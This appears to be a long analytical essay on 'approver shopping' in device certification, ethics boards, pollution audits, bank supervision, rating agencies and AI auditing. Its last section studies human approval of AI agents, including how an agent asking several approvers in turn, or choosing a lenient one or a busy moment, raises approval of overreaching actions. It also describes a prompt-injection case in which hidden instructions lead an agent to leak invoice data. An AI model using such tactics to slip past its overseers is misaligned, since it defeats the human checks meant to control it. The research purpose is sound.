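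A BMJ press release carried by Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), reports that the certifiers, known as notified bodies, competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients". An employee of a Turkish notified body called certification a "money making business". EVPU, in Slovakia, offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application, although European law banned certifiers from acting as consultants. Some notified bodies were willing to skip crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. The reporters also visited a firm in Seoul that described itself as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012)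 reports that the firm's staff said in a sales pitch that they could effectively guarantee the implant access to the European market.

Certifiers that promise high success rates make it easy for an applicant to choose a lenient one in advance.

The reporters then submitted their full file. The BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), wrote in *Undercover action* that the notified body which received it was happy with the design and would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. The body had therefore approved the design provisionally but had not yet issued a certificate. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, identifies the body as EVPU. The reporters had secretly filmed EVPU's staff saying that its price was good and its work very fast. Newcastle University's *Telegraph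 reports on undercover investigation* says that a Czech body also gave provisional approval, and that its fee depended on whether the device passed. Such a fee would give a certifier the same incentive as the rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model, which earn nothing from an unfavourable rating.

Several certifiers and officials disputed the story. ITC said it had complied with the law. A spokesman for another certifier, SGS, said its technical review would have found the problems with an all-metal hip and kept it from getting the CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The Hungarian authorities investigated the country's notified bodies and cleared them. *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, from Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, states that these bodies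 knew the implant's risks and had given the reporters no certificate, contract or offer because there was too little data about it.

SGS had a point, because sales staff may promise more than reviewers will deliver. Most of the 14 never reviewed the full file. Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a news website, reported that only four of the 14 raised concerns, but quoting a price without raising concerns is not approval. The Hungarian reply is harder to reconcile with the BMJ's report that one Hungarian certifier said its clients rarely "if ever" failed. Both could be true if certifiers turn away hopeless products before manufacturers formally apply.

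In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, defended the system but accepted that it needed improvement, noting that the number of notified bodies had almost doubled since the system began. Its members agreed to make a voluntary code of conduct compulsory for themselves.

The rules were also lenient. Manufacturers could often avoid testing an implant on patients by arguing that it resembled one already on the market. According to ICIJ, the American company Zimmer got an all-metal hip certified this way in 2003. A German judge later ruled that the implant should never have gone on sale, and Zimmer appealed. If every notified body would have accepted the same argument, Zimmer had no need to look for a lenient one. The fake hip may have succeeded partly because the rules were lenient, although its file, unlike a normal application,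 openly reported a danger.

### What an undercover test can establish

Both investigations showed that an applicant can find a lenient approver without much effort. GAO found one among three boards, and the reporters found at least one among 14 certifiers. Neither result shows how common such approvers are. GAO chose its three boards for their light paperwork, and even if it had chosen them at random, one approval out of three would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 91 percent for the share of boards that would approve the study.

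GAO's result may also overstate how much the boards differed in leniency. Kutz mentions the false claim of FDA clearance only when discussing Coast, the board that approved the study. If the other two boards did not receive that claim, the three were judging different information, and Coast's main fault was accepting the claim as true.

Tests with fake applicants cannot show how often real applicants shop for lenient approvers. GAO's fake board gave better evidence because real companies responded to it, but it had advertised speed and service, not leniency, and Kutz does not report how many companies saw the advertisements. There is also no sign that the company that sent the board a protocol had been refused elsewhere. This shows only that a company may send a study of invasive surgery to a board it can know very little about.

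There is some evidence about real device manufacturers. ICIJ reports that by 2008 officials at the European Commission knew that notified bodies competing for business were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing supporting evidence. In UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012), published a week after the fake hip story, a committee of MPs warned of evidence that manufacturers were seeking approval in the countries with the least stringent regimes. The MPs called this "forum shopping". They proposed a public record of every approach from a manufacturer to any notified body, so that forum shopping could be identified. The FDA had lacked this kind of record for ethics boards in 2006, and the proposal implies that nobody could count forum shopping in Europe either. (A later EU law took the narrower step of making manufacturers disclose earlier refusals.)

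Some applicants change the type of approval they need. Decisions by the European Food Safety Authority had stopped companies from claiming that cranberry products treat urinary infections. In 2012 a Dutch engineer, Maikel Hendriks, had a cranberry pill classed as a medical device, ICIJ reports. A German notified body certified it, so he could make claims that his rivals could not. Several competitors soon got certificates for similar pills from notified bodies in France and Britain. The European Commission eventually ruled that the active ingredient could not be a device, though Hendriks disputes that the ruling covers his pill. A record of applications to notified bodies would not have shown the earlier unfavourable decisions, because a food regulator made them.

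### One protocol, many boards

Researchers can measure disagreement between ethics boards without deceiving anyone, because a study run at several hospitals has often needed approval from a separate board at each. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American boards and found that the boards varied in how they reviewed research and what they decided.

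*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) describes how ethics review of one low-risk project varied across 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Green and colleagues designed the project to qualify for a shortened review. Ten sites gave it one, 31 required a full review, one rejected it as too risky, and one exempted it from review although it did not qualify for an exemption. The reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

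These results show inconsistency, but very little leniency. Only one of the 43 sites rejected the project, so a researcher who was refused there and went elsewhere would not have been shopping for a lenient board. Studies like this one usually involve research that most boards find acceptable, so they can show whether boards are too strict or too slow with a sound protocol, but not whether any would approve a dangerous one. GAO did use a dangerous protocol, but tested only three boards with it.

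Sending one bad protocol to many boards cannot show whether a board that approves it is lenient or approved it by chance. If one board in ten approves the protocol, every board might have a 10 percent chance of approving any bad protocol, or one board might approve them all and the other nine none. To find out, researchers would have to send the same ten boards a second bad protocol. The board that approved the first would have a 10 percent chance of approving the second if approvals are random, but would certainly approve it if that board approves every bad protocol. An applicant could choose a lenient board in advance only if approvals are not random.

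The evidence of consistent differences is a little stronger for device certifiers. An employee of one notified body told the undercover reporters that these bodies differed in their approach to certification. In a published response to *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012), the BMJ's main article on the investigation, a reader wrote that three competing German certifiers had quite different internal policies for judging clinical data. A manufacturer that knew those policies could deliberately choose a more lenient certifier. But neither the employee nor the reader gave any figures.

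### How boards are owned, paid and inspected

Independent boards nearly doubled their share of investigational drug research between 2012 and 2021, and new requirements that studies at several sites use a single board may increase it further. But GAO's 2023 report found that the number of independent boards had fallen, largely because of mergers. Private equity investment, in which funds buy companies to sell later at a profit, contributed to the decline. Two large companies, WCG and Advarra, grew by combining separate boards.

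Consolidation of ethics boards makes shopping harder in some ways and easier in others. With fewer boards, an applicant has fewer chances to find one that disagrees with the rest, and a company that owns several boards could check whether one of them has already refused a study. But some policymakers worry that for-profit boards may put the number of studies they review ahead of protecting participants. A large board also loses much of its income when a major sponsor leaves, as bank supervisors did when a large bank left.

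Inspectors could in principle catch a board that lowered its standards to keep customers. But OHRP aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. The United States had about 2,300 boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. At that rate, inspecting them all once would take roughly 13 to 17 years, depending on whether an inspection covers a whole organisation or a single board. Inspectors do not choose boards at random, so a board that reviews many studies is likely to be inspected sooner.

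Inspections also check only whether a board follows federal regulations, not whether its reviews protect people. Neither agency had assessed how effective the reviews were, partly because no validated measure exists and partly because boards are only one of several protections for participants. GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure effectiveness and assess each year whether they inspect enough boards, and the health department agreed. After the 2009 test, OHRP had also added a disclaimer to its website that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

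### The case for letting researchers choose

Many researchers think being unable to leave a board is the greater danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes scientific and technological innovation, argues that academic researchers are "captive users" of their own university's board. Federal rules let universities rely on outside boards, and companies that run trials at universities routinely use them, but universities usually deny their academics that choice.

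IFP traces the problem to a crackdown on universities after several research scandals. Between 1998 and 2002, the health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, and its inspectors focused mostly on paperwork. Universities hired compliance staff, who had more reason to prevent another suspension than to help research start quickly. IFP found boards that had delayed important research by more than a year. In the worst case, a study of a rare disease waited two and a half years for approval, though it used only stored samples. The university had discouraged the investigators from writing their own application, and the employee who wrote it for them took six months to produce a first draft.

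If boards behave like this, a researcher who avoids one may have nothing to hide. IFP notes that boards deliberate in private and that researchers have no formal way to appeal. Where there is no appeal, researchers can correct a mistaken refusal only by taking the study to another board. Surveys have found that researchers support the ethical principles behind review but find the process arbitrary, and the health department acknowledged in 2011 that some boards tend to overestimate risks. IFP also cites a review of 52 studies, which found that boards judged identical protocols differently because of local practices and interpretations, not differences in risk.

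Delay can also cause deaths. IFP cites an estimate that several thousand people died because of delays to ISIS-2, a heart attack treatment trial published in 1988. Patients who die waiting for a treatment are harder to identify than participants injured in a bad trial, so a board has less reason to think about those patients.

IFP therefore proposes giving federally funded researchers the right to choose an outside board. Their university could not retaliate or repeat the outside board's review. Universities would also have to stop paying for their boards out of the general overhead in research grants, so that researchers could see what each board charged. IFP expects competition to make boards faster, clearer and more rigorous.

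Independent boards might be more rigorous because they review thousands of protocols a year, which can build expertise in types of trial that a university board rarely sees, and because they do not answer to the university. IFP illustrates the need for independence with the case of Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. The trial's lead researcher had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university had waived parts of its own conflict-of-interest policy and received research funding from the company. The people overseeing the trial were mostly university staff. A choice of boards would have allowed such a researcher to use a more independent one, but would not have required him to do so.

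An independent board has a different conflict of interest, because it needs the applicant's business. IFP responds that outside boards must meet the same federal requirements as university boards, and that the most widely used ones are accredited by a private association, as sponsors increasingly demand. Accreditation might exclude the worst boards, and boards with a reputation to protect have more to lose from a scandal, as Coast's closure shows. But before GAO tested it, Coast had also been subject to federal requirements and had worked for major drug companies.

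IFP's own comparison of university and independent boards covered timing and cost. Its detailed timings came from one Veterans Affairs medical centre, for 2009 to 2011, and one independent board, BRANY, which four New York medical centres had founded because their own boards were too slow. Informal conversations with academics suggested that the Veterans Affairs figures were typical. This is reasonable evidence that some independent boards are faster, but it doesn't show whether they protect participants as well. GAO found that nobody yet knows how to measure that.

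Researchers choosing a board could easily compare prices and waiting times but could not tell which board was best at spotting danger. The participants, who would benefit most from a careful board, would not be the ones choosing. Boards would therefore compete mainly on speed and price.

The dispute partly depends on which mistakes are more common. If boards mostly refuse or delay sound studies, a second opinion does more good than harm. The stakes also differ between studies. A wrongful approval carries little risk for a stored-samples study like the one that waited two and a half years, but for an implant or an untested drug it may be much worse than a delay. The disclosure rule that the FDA abandoned in 2006 would have let researchers leave an unreasonable board without hiding its refusal, because they would have had to tell the next board why the first had said no.

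## Experiments and reforms that restricted the choice

In the markets described so far, applicants chose their own approvers, and researchers had to infer what would have happened without that choice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists working with the pollution regulator took the choice away from half the factories in a trial and compared them with the rest. Lawmakers elsewhere have restricted the choice in other ways, usually without measuring the results.

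### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order required the most polluting factories in Gujarat to submit an annual environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how these audits ordinarily work. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. A report that shows a violation can lead to a fine or closure, so the factory wants one that shows compliance.

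The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

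The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants in the treatment group, and the plant had to use that auditor. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

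The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges took unannounced measurements at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just below the legal limit. An auditor who invents a reading has a reason to pick one that passes but isn't suspiciously low. The table shows the share of readings for airborne particles from boilers that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

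| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that chose their auditor, 7 percent of particle readings were over the limit in the auditors' reports, compared with 59 percent in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, these auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The treatment reduced that overstatement by 23 points, or about 80 percent.

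Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked both for plants they were assigned to and for plants that had hired them. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at one that had hired it. If plants had only been choosing lenient firms with fixed standards, each firm would have reported the same way for both groups. The false reports therefore look mainly like the result of firms catering to the plants that hired them, though firms had a reason to cater only because plants could hire another firm.

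Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up seem to have been the dirtiest, which risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up fewer than one in ten of the regulator's responses when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than seven in ten when they found pollution above ten times the limit.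 A plant slightly over the limit could therefore receive an accurate report and continue much as before.

### Why the trial does not isolate random assignment

Every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms together, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor whom the plant cannot dismiss may still take a bribe, or keep the fee and make up the numbers. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor who expects to be checked still knows that a reputation for leniency will attract customers. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, auditors won't do it even when they are assigned at random.

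Two of the parts, accuracy-based pay and back-checks, also have some separate evidence. Reported pollution at treatment plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect pay. The other plants showed no such jump. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because it assumes that nothing else changed for the treatment plants then. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also made a difference, since audit firms reported more accurately at control plants if the colleges had recently back-checked another of their clients.

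No comparable evidence exists for random assignment on its own. The comparison within audit firms shows that the same people behave differently under different rules, but assigned auditors differed from hired ones in their fees and their risk of being checked, as well as in who chose them. The trial is good evidence that the package of changes worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lottery.

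Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including pollution controls, and that the benefits of lower pollution were about $7,300 per plant, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the arrangement lasted longer than two years. Reassigning auditors could be expensive in other kinds of auditing. Financial auditors, for example, need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year.

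A plant with an assigned auditor could not replace an auditor who measured badly. Back-checks offer some protection, since they can reveal a reading that is too high as easily as one that is too low. However, they covered only a fifth of the readings.

### Abolishing a lenient supervisor

In July 2011 the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, abolished one approver, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Countrywide had switched to in 2007. The act moved the savings institutions under the office's supervision to the OCC and the FDIC.

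Abolishing a lenient approver does more to stop applicants who choose an approver in advance than those who ask several in turn. In the earlier example of ten approvers, one of them much more lenient than the rest, an applicant with a bad case who chooses in advance succeeds 55 percent of the time. Removing the lenient approver cuts this to 5 percent. If the approvers' mistakes are independent, an applicant with a bad case who asks all the remaining nine in turn still has a 37 percent chance of approval, down from 72 percent with all ten.

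*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) studies what happened to the thrifts, which made up about a tenth of American deposit-taking institutions. All of them had to change supervisor, whatever their condition. This avoids the main difficulty in Rezende's study of charter switching, which is that the banks that moved had chosen to. Few thrifts escaped the change by switching charter, which was rare both before and after the reform.

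The new supervisors were stricter. Thrifts became more likely to recognise losses on their loans, a step that a lenient supervisor may let a bank postpone. In their formal agreements with thrifts, the new supervisors more often asked for better stress tests, closer monitoring of collateral, and checks on whether senior managers were qualified. More directors and executives also left the thrifts.

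Granja and Leuz found that under stricter supervision, former OTS thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average, relative to other banks lending in the same county in the same year. Stricter supervision could have reduced lending, because a bank that admits to losses has less capital to lend against. The increase was concentrated in thrifts with plenty of capital, especially those that had changed their management practices. Thrifts with below-average capital lent less to small businesses, so some borrowers probably lost out.

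The 2008 crisis complicates the comparison because it did the most damage in mortgage lending, the thrifts' main business, so they might have moved towards business loans under any supervisor. Granja and Leuz found that thrifts were already moving away from mortgages before the OTS closed, but that this shift did not explain the rise in small-business lending. The thrifts also did not appear to be taking on riskier loans to make up for lower profits.

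Better management raised thrifts' operating expenses. Their interest income also rose, but their return on assets did not improve. This helps explain why they had not made the changes on their own and might have preferred a supervisor that did not ask for them.

The study offers a little support for the Cato Institute's earlier argument that several regulators bring different points of view. The increase in small-business lending was smaller where the local OCC office had more experience of banks that held many mortgages. Granja and Leuz take this as a sign that supervisors less familiar with such banks steered thrifts towards commercial lending. A specialised supervisor may be lenient towards its industry but also understand it better, so closing it can remove expertise along with leniency.

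### Restricting when a bank can leave

Dodd-Frank left banks free to choose between federal and state charters but limited when they could change. Section 612 of the act bars a bank from converting between a national and a state charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or a memorandum of understanding with its supervisor, over a significant supervisory matter. (A memorandum of understanding is a less formal agreement in which the bank promises to correct specific problems.)

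A bank under the ban can still convert if its prospective federal supervisor sends the current one a plan for dealing with the problem and the current supervisor does not object within 30 days. The new supervisor must then carry out the plan.

A ban that begins only once an order is in force would not have stopped Colonial Bank from leaving the OCC in 2008, because the agency was still drafting its order. Such a ban also gives a bank that expects trouble a reason to leave early. Section 612 deals with this partly through disclosure. A converting bank must send its application to its current federal supervisor, which must tell the prospective supervisor about any proceedings likely to lead to an order soon and share the relevant files. However, the OCC did coordinate with Colonial's new supervisors, and the bank still failed.

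No study seems to have measured whether section 612 reduced shopping or bank failures. Conversion counts, such as Mullin's figures for the years after the crisis, are a poor guide because they do not show how many troubled banks wanted to move but could not, or how many left before an order arrived. A better test would be whether banks still convert unusually often in the months before their supervisor would have acted, but that would require confidential examination records.

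The ban can harm banks whose supervisor is wrong. A bank under a mistaken order can switch supervisors only if the one that issued the order doesn't object, and that supervisor is unlikely to think the order mistaken. The bank can appeal or go to court, but it has to comply in the meantime. Rosen suggests that some examiners discourage sound but unfamiliar business, so this harm may occur in practice. The ban limits the harm by applying only while an order or memorandum over a significant matter is in force, so a bank that merely finds its examiners slow or unsympathetic can still switch.

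### Telling the next certifier about a refusal

Article 53 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, still lets a manufacturer choose any notified body qualified to assess the type of device. But the manufacturer may no longer apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must declare whether it has withdrawn an application from another notified body before a decision, and give information about any earlier refusal. In 2006, the FDA decided not to adopt a roughly similar disclosure requirement for research protocols.

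Without the rule on withdrawals, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw its application and truthfully tell the next certifier that nobody had refused its device. Notified bodies must also report withdrawn applications to one another through a European database and record refused certificates there, so the regulation doesn't rely only on the manufacturer's honesty. This shared record makes it much easier to detect applicants who keep quiet about earlier applications, which the FDA had worried it could not do. However, the EU was slow to complete the database and made its use compulsory only in 2026.

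A disclosed refusal helps only if the next approver treats it as evidence. In the earlier example of 100 applications, a third approver that did not know about two previous refusals kept its usual standard, and more than two-thirds of its approvals were bad. An approver that knew about the refusals might be stricter, wrongly passing 2 percent of bad applications instead of 10 and wrongly refusing 30 percent of good ones instead of 10. Slightly more than a third of its approvals would then be bad, but good applicants who had already been refused twice by mistake would be three times as likely to be refused again.

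Article 53 also does little to stop manufacturers from choosing a lenient certifier before they apply. The reporters with the fake hip learned a good deal about certifiers' attitudes by asking for quotations, before they had applied to any of them. A manufacturer with a reliable tip about a lenient certifier can go there first and have no refusal to declare. The regulation tries to deal with leniency separately, by designating and monitoring certifiers more strictly.

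There seems to be no published estimate of how Article 53 has affected refusals, withdrawals or unsafe devices. Any estimate would have to separate the article's effect from those of the regulation's many other changes, including tougher demands for clinical evidence. The article's burden on manufacturers is hard to isolate for the same reason. Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new regulation than under the old rules, and the resulting queues led the EU to extend its deadlines in 2023. Article 53 did not cause that shortage, but its ban on parallel applications is a greater burden when applications take a long time, because a manufacturer that chose a slow certifier cannot try another at the same time.

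### One ethics board for every site

American research rules increasingly require one ethics board to decide for all the hospitals in a study. In January 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, began requiring this for most multisite studies it funds. The Common Rule, which governs research that most federal agencies fund or conduct, has required it for most multisite research in the United States since January 2020. Exceptions apply where another law requires more than one review or the agency decides that a single board would be unsuitable. In September 2022 the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the research it regulates.

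The reform was mainly intended to reduce duplication, such as the repeated reviews of one low-risk project in Green and colleagues' study. But it also lets one lenient board approve a study at every hospital. Suppose a sponsor wants to run a dangerous study at ten hospitals, and each hospital's board has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. With separate reviews, the study opens at one hospital on average and has a 65 percent chance of opening at one or more. If one of the ten boards, chosen at random, decides for all ten hospitals, the study has a 90 percent chance of opening nowhere and a 10 percent chance of opening at all ten, so the average is still one. If the sponsor can instead choose a board that it knows has a 55 percent chance of approving the study, the average rises to 5.5.

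A single board therefore protects participants better than separate ones only if it is at least as careful, so its selection matters. Under the Common Rule, the federal agency that supports the study identifies the board, or the lead institution proposes one and the agency accepts it. The researchers' own institution may make the first choice, but the agency, which has no stake in a quick approval, can reject it. Privately funded trials lack this check because the sponsor usually hires the board, as it did before.

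A single review would have prevented the situation Robert Nelson described to the FDA, in which his board in Philadelphia rejected a study that other institutions went on to run. But a mistaken refusal does more harm under single review, because it stops the study everywhere instead of at one hospital. The Common Rule does not make the refusal binding on other boards, so the lead institution could propose a different board, but the federal agency supporting the study would have to agree. Hospitals also lose some influence over research on their own patients, although they can still decline to take part.

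Nobody appears to have measured whether single review has led to fewer unsafe approvals. Part of the reason is that, as of GAO's 2023 report, there was still no validated measure of how well ethics boards protect people. The hours and days that a single review saves are much easier to count.

### Assigning the rating agency

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have stopped issuers of structured products from choosing the agency for their first rating. A new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would have assigned an agency to each product, for example by lottery or rotation. Issuers could still have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice.

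The final version of Dodd-Frank replaced the plan with a study. Section 939F required the SEC to examine ways of assigning rating agencies and then set up a system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the commission held in May 2013. The SEC never introduced an assignment system, so there are no effects to measure.

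The SEC relied mostly on disclosure and on rules for the agencies' internal conduct. Under a rule that took effect in 2010, an issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured product must make the same information available to other agencies through a protected website. Those agencies can then publish ratings the issuer didn't request. Such ratings would make selective disclosure harder, because the issuer can't suppress a rating it didn't buy, but agencies have little reason to do unpaid work on a complicated security. In 2014 the SEC adopted further rules that separated the agencies' analysts from their sales staff and required the agencies to disclose more about how their past ratings had performed.

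In 2009 the SEC also proposed that issuers disclose the preliminary ratings they had obtained from other agencies, which would have addressed shadow ratings directly, but it did not adopt the proposal.

Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had instead tried to change how rating agencies were paid, reaching an agreement with them in 2008 that required payment up front. Bolton and colleagues show with a model that an issuer that has paid up front can still withhold a bad rating. An agency may also still have a reason to please an issuer if it hopes to rate the issuer's next deal.

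Critics of assignment worried that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Bolton and colleagues raise the same concern about agencies paid in advance. An agency might also be assigned an unusual security that it was not suited to rate, and investors might treat a rating from an officially assigned agency as if the government stood behind it. Under the Senate's plan, an issuer whose first rating was mistakenly low could have bought a second, but it could not have hidden the first.

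In the Gujarat trial, assigned auditors did better work than chosen ones, which gives some reason for optimism about assigning rating agencies. But the assigned auditors also faced back-checks, and pollution is far easier to check than a credit rating. A second team could measure the same chimney within weeks, whereas it may take ten or twenty years to learn the true quality of a long-term bond. An assignment board for ratings would need a quicker way to judge accuracy, such as having a second agency re-rate a random sample of securities. That would show whether the two agencies agreed, but not whether both had made the same mistake, as rating agencies did with mortgage securities before 2008.

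### Auditors of AI developers

Two American states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and neither takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest AI models. From 2028, each must "retain a third party" every year to audit its compliance with the act's safety requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits. The auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot lawfully keep an unfavourable report to itself. But no state body assigns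 or approves the auditor, and the developer may hire a different one the next year. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria and procedures for designating qualified auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. These may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fees don't depend on the result. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor or specify who selects it, which in practice leaves the choice to the company. Under both laws, an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer, even though its fee can't depend on its verdict. Neither law includes random assignment, payment from a central fund or routine back-checks of the auditor's work, which were among the main changes made in Gujarat.

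## Tests and surveys of AI agents that need human approval

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an AI agent favours the most lenient approver when it can choose among several authorised humans. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a task that needs a sign-off, a list of three managers and a record of how each had ruled on earlier requests, then counting how often it asked the most lenient one. For comparison, other agents would get the same list without the record. All three managers would have to reply equally quickly, since an agent might reasonably prefer a fast answer.

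The existing evidence is indirect. It concerns the conditions that approver shopping depends on, such as whether approvers make different mistakes and whether an agent would ask someone else after a refusal.

### How often people approve too much

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

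One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The agent then consulted them only on the kinds they had marked "ask".

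The first group approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw, the second 46 percent and the third 67 percent. Yan warns that these figures don't show that writing rules made people more lenient. Participants in the third group saw an overreaching action only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, so the 67 percent leaves out everything they had already banned. Including the actions their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60 percent of overreaching actions in this group went ahead. This filtering therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but the three arrangements differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

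Based on the first group's approval rates for each action, an agent that asked up to three random members of that group about each overreaching action, stopping at the first yes, would get about 73 percent of these actions approved, compared with 40 percent if it asked one person. It would not need to know anything about the people it asked. Some of the overreach was mild. Without the mildest action, a call to the airport that 88 percent approved, the figures are 68 and 32 percent. The participants had no money or data of their own at stake, and might have been stricter if they had.

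People may also approve a harmful action because they can't see what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

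They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
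| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell from 55 to 32.5 percent as the screens gave more information. The last screen only rearranged the facts shown on the third, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Only 20 people used each screen. Half the requests were unsafe, which is probably far more than most approvers see at work, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

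These results show that an approver's leniency depends partly on how the request is displayed. Suppose one manager reviews requests in a one-line notification on her phone and another reviews them in a full log on his computer. She may approve more bad requests than he does even if she is just as careful, so an agent shopping for approval would gain by asking her.

### Whether some approvers are more lenient than others

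Both studies report group averages and don't measure how lenient each person was. Neither showed anyone enough bad requests to rank individuals. If someone approves three of the six unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, the 95 percent confidence interval for that person's true approval rate runs from about 12 to 88 percent.

The rules that Yan's third group wrote give some evidence that people differ. For private information, 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". The first ten participants' rules would have blocked an agent from reading bank records, while the last two participants' rules would have let it read them without asking.

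A survey of people who use coding agents at work suggests similar differences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered its questions on permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. About 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never give it administrator-level control of a computer, which suggests that many of the others sometimes would. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how carefully people read the requests.

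The same person can also be strict at one time and lenient at another. About a third of the respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the agent's work. In Yan's study, participants in the third group approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites research showing that how well human approval works varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. An agent might therefore get a lenient answer by choosing when to ask, even if only one person is authorised to approve.

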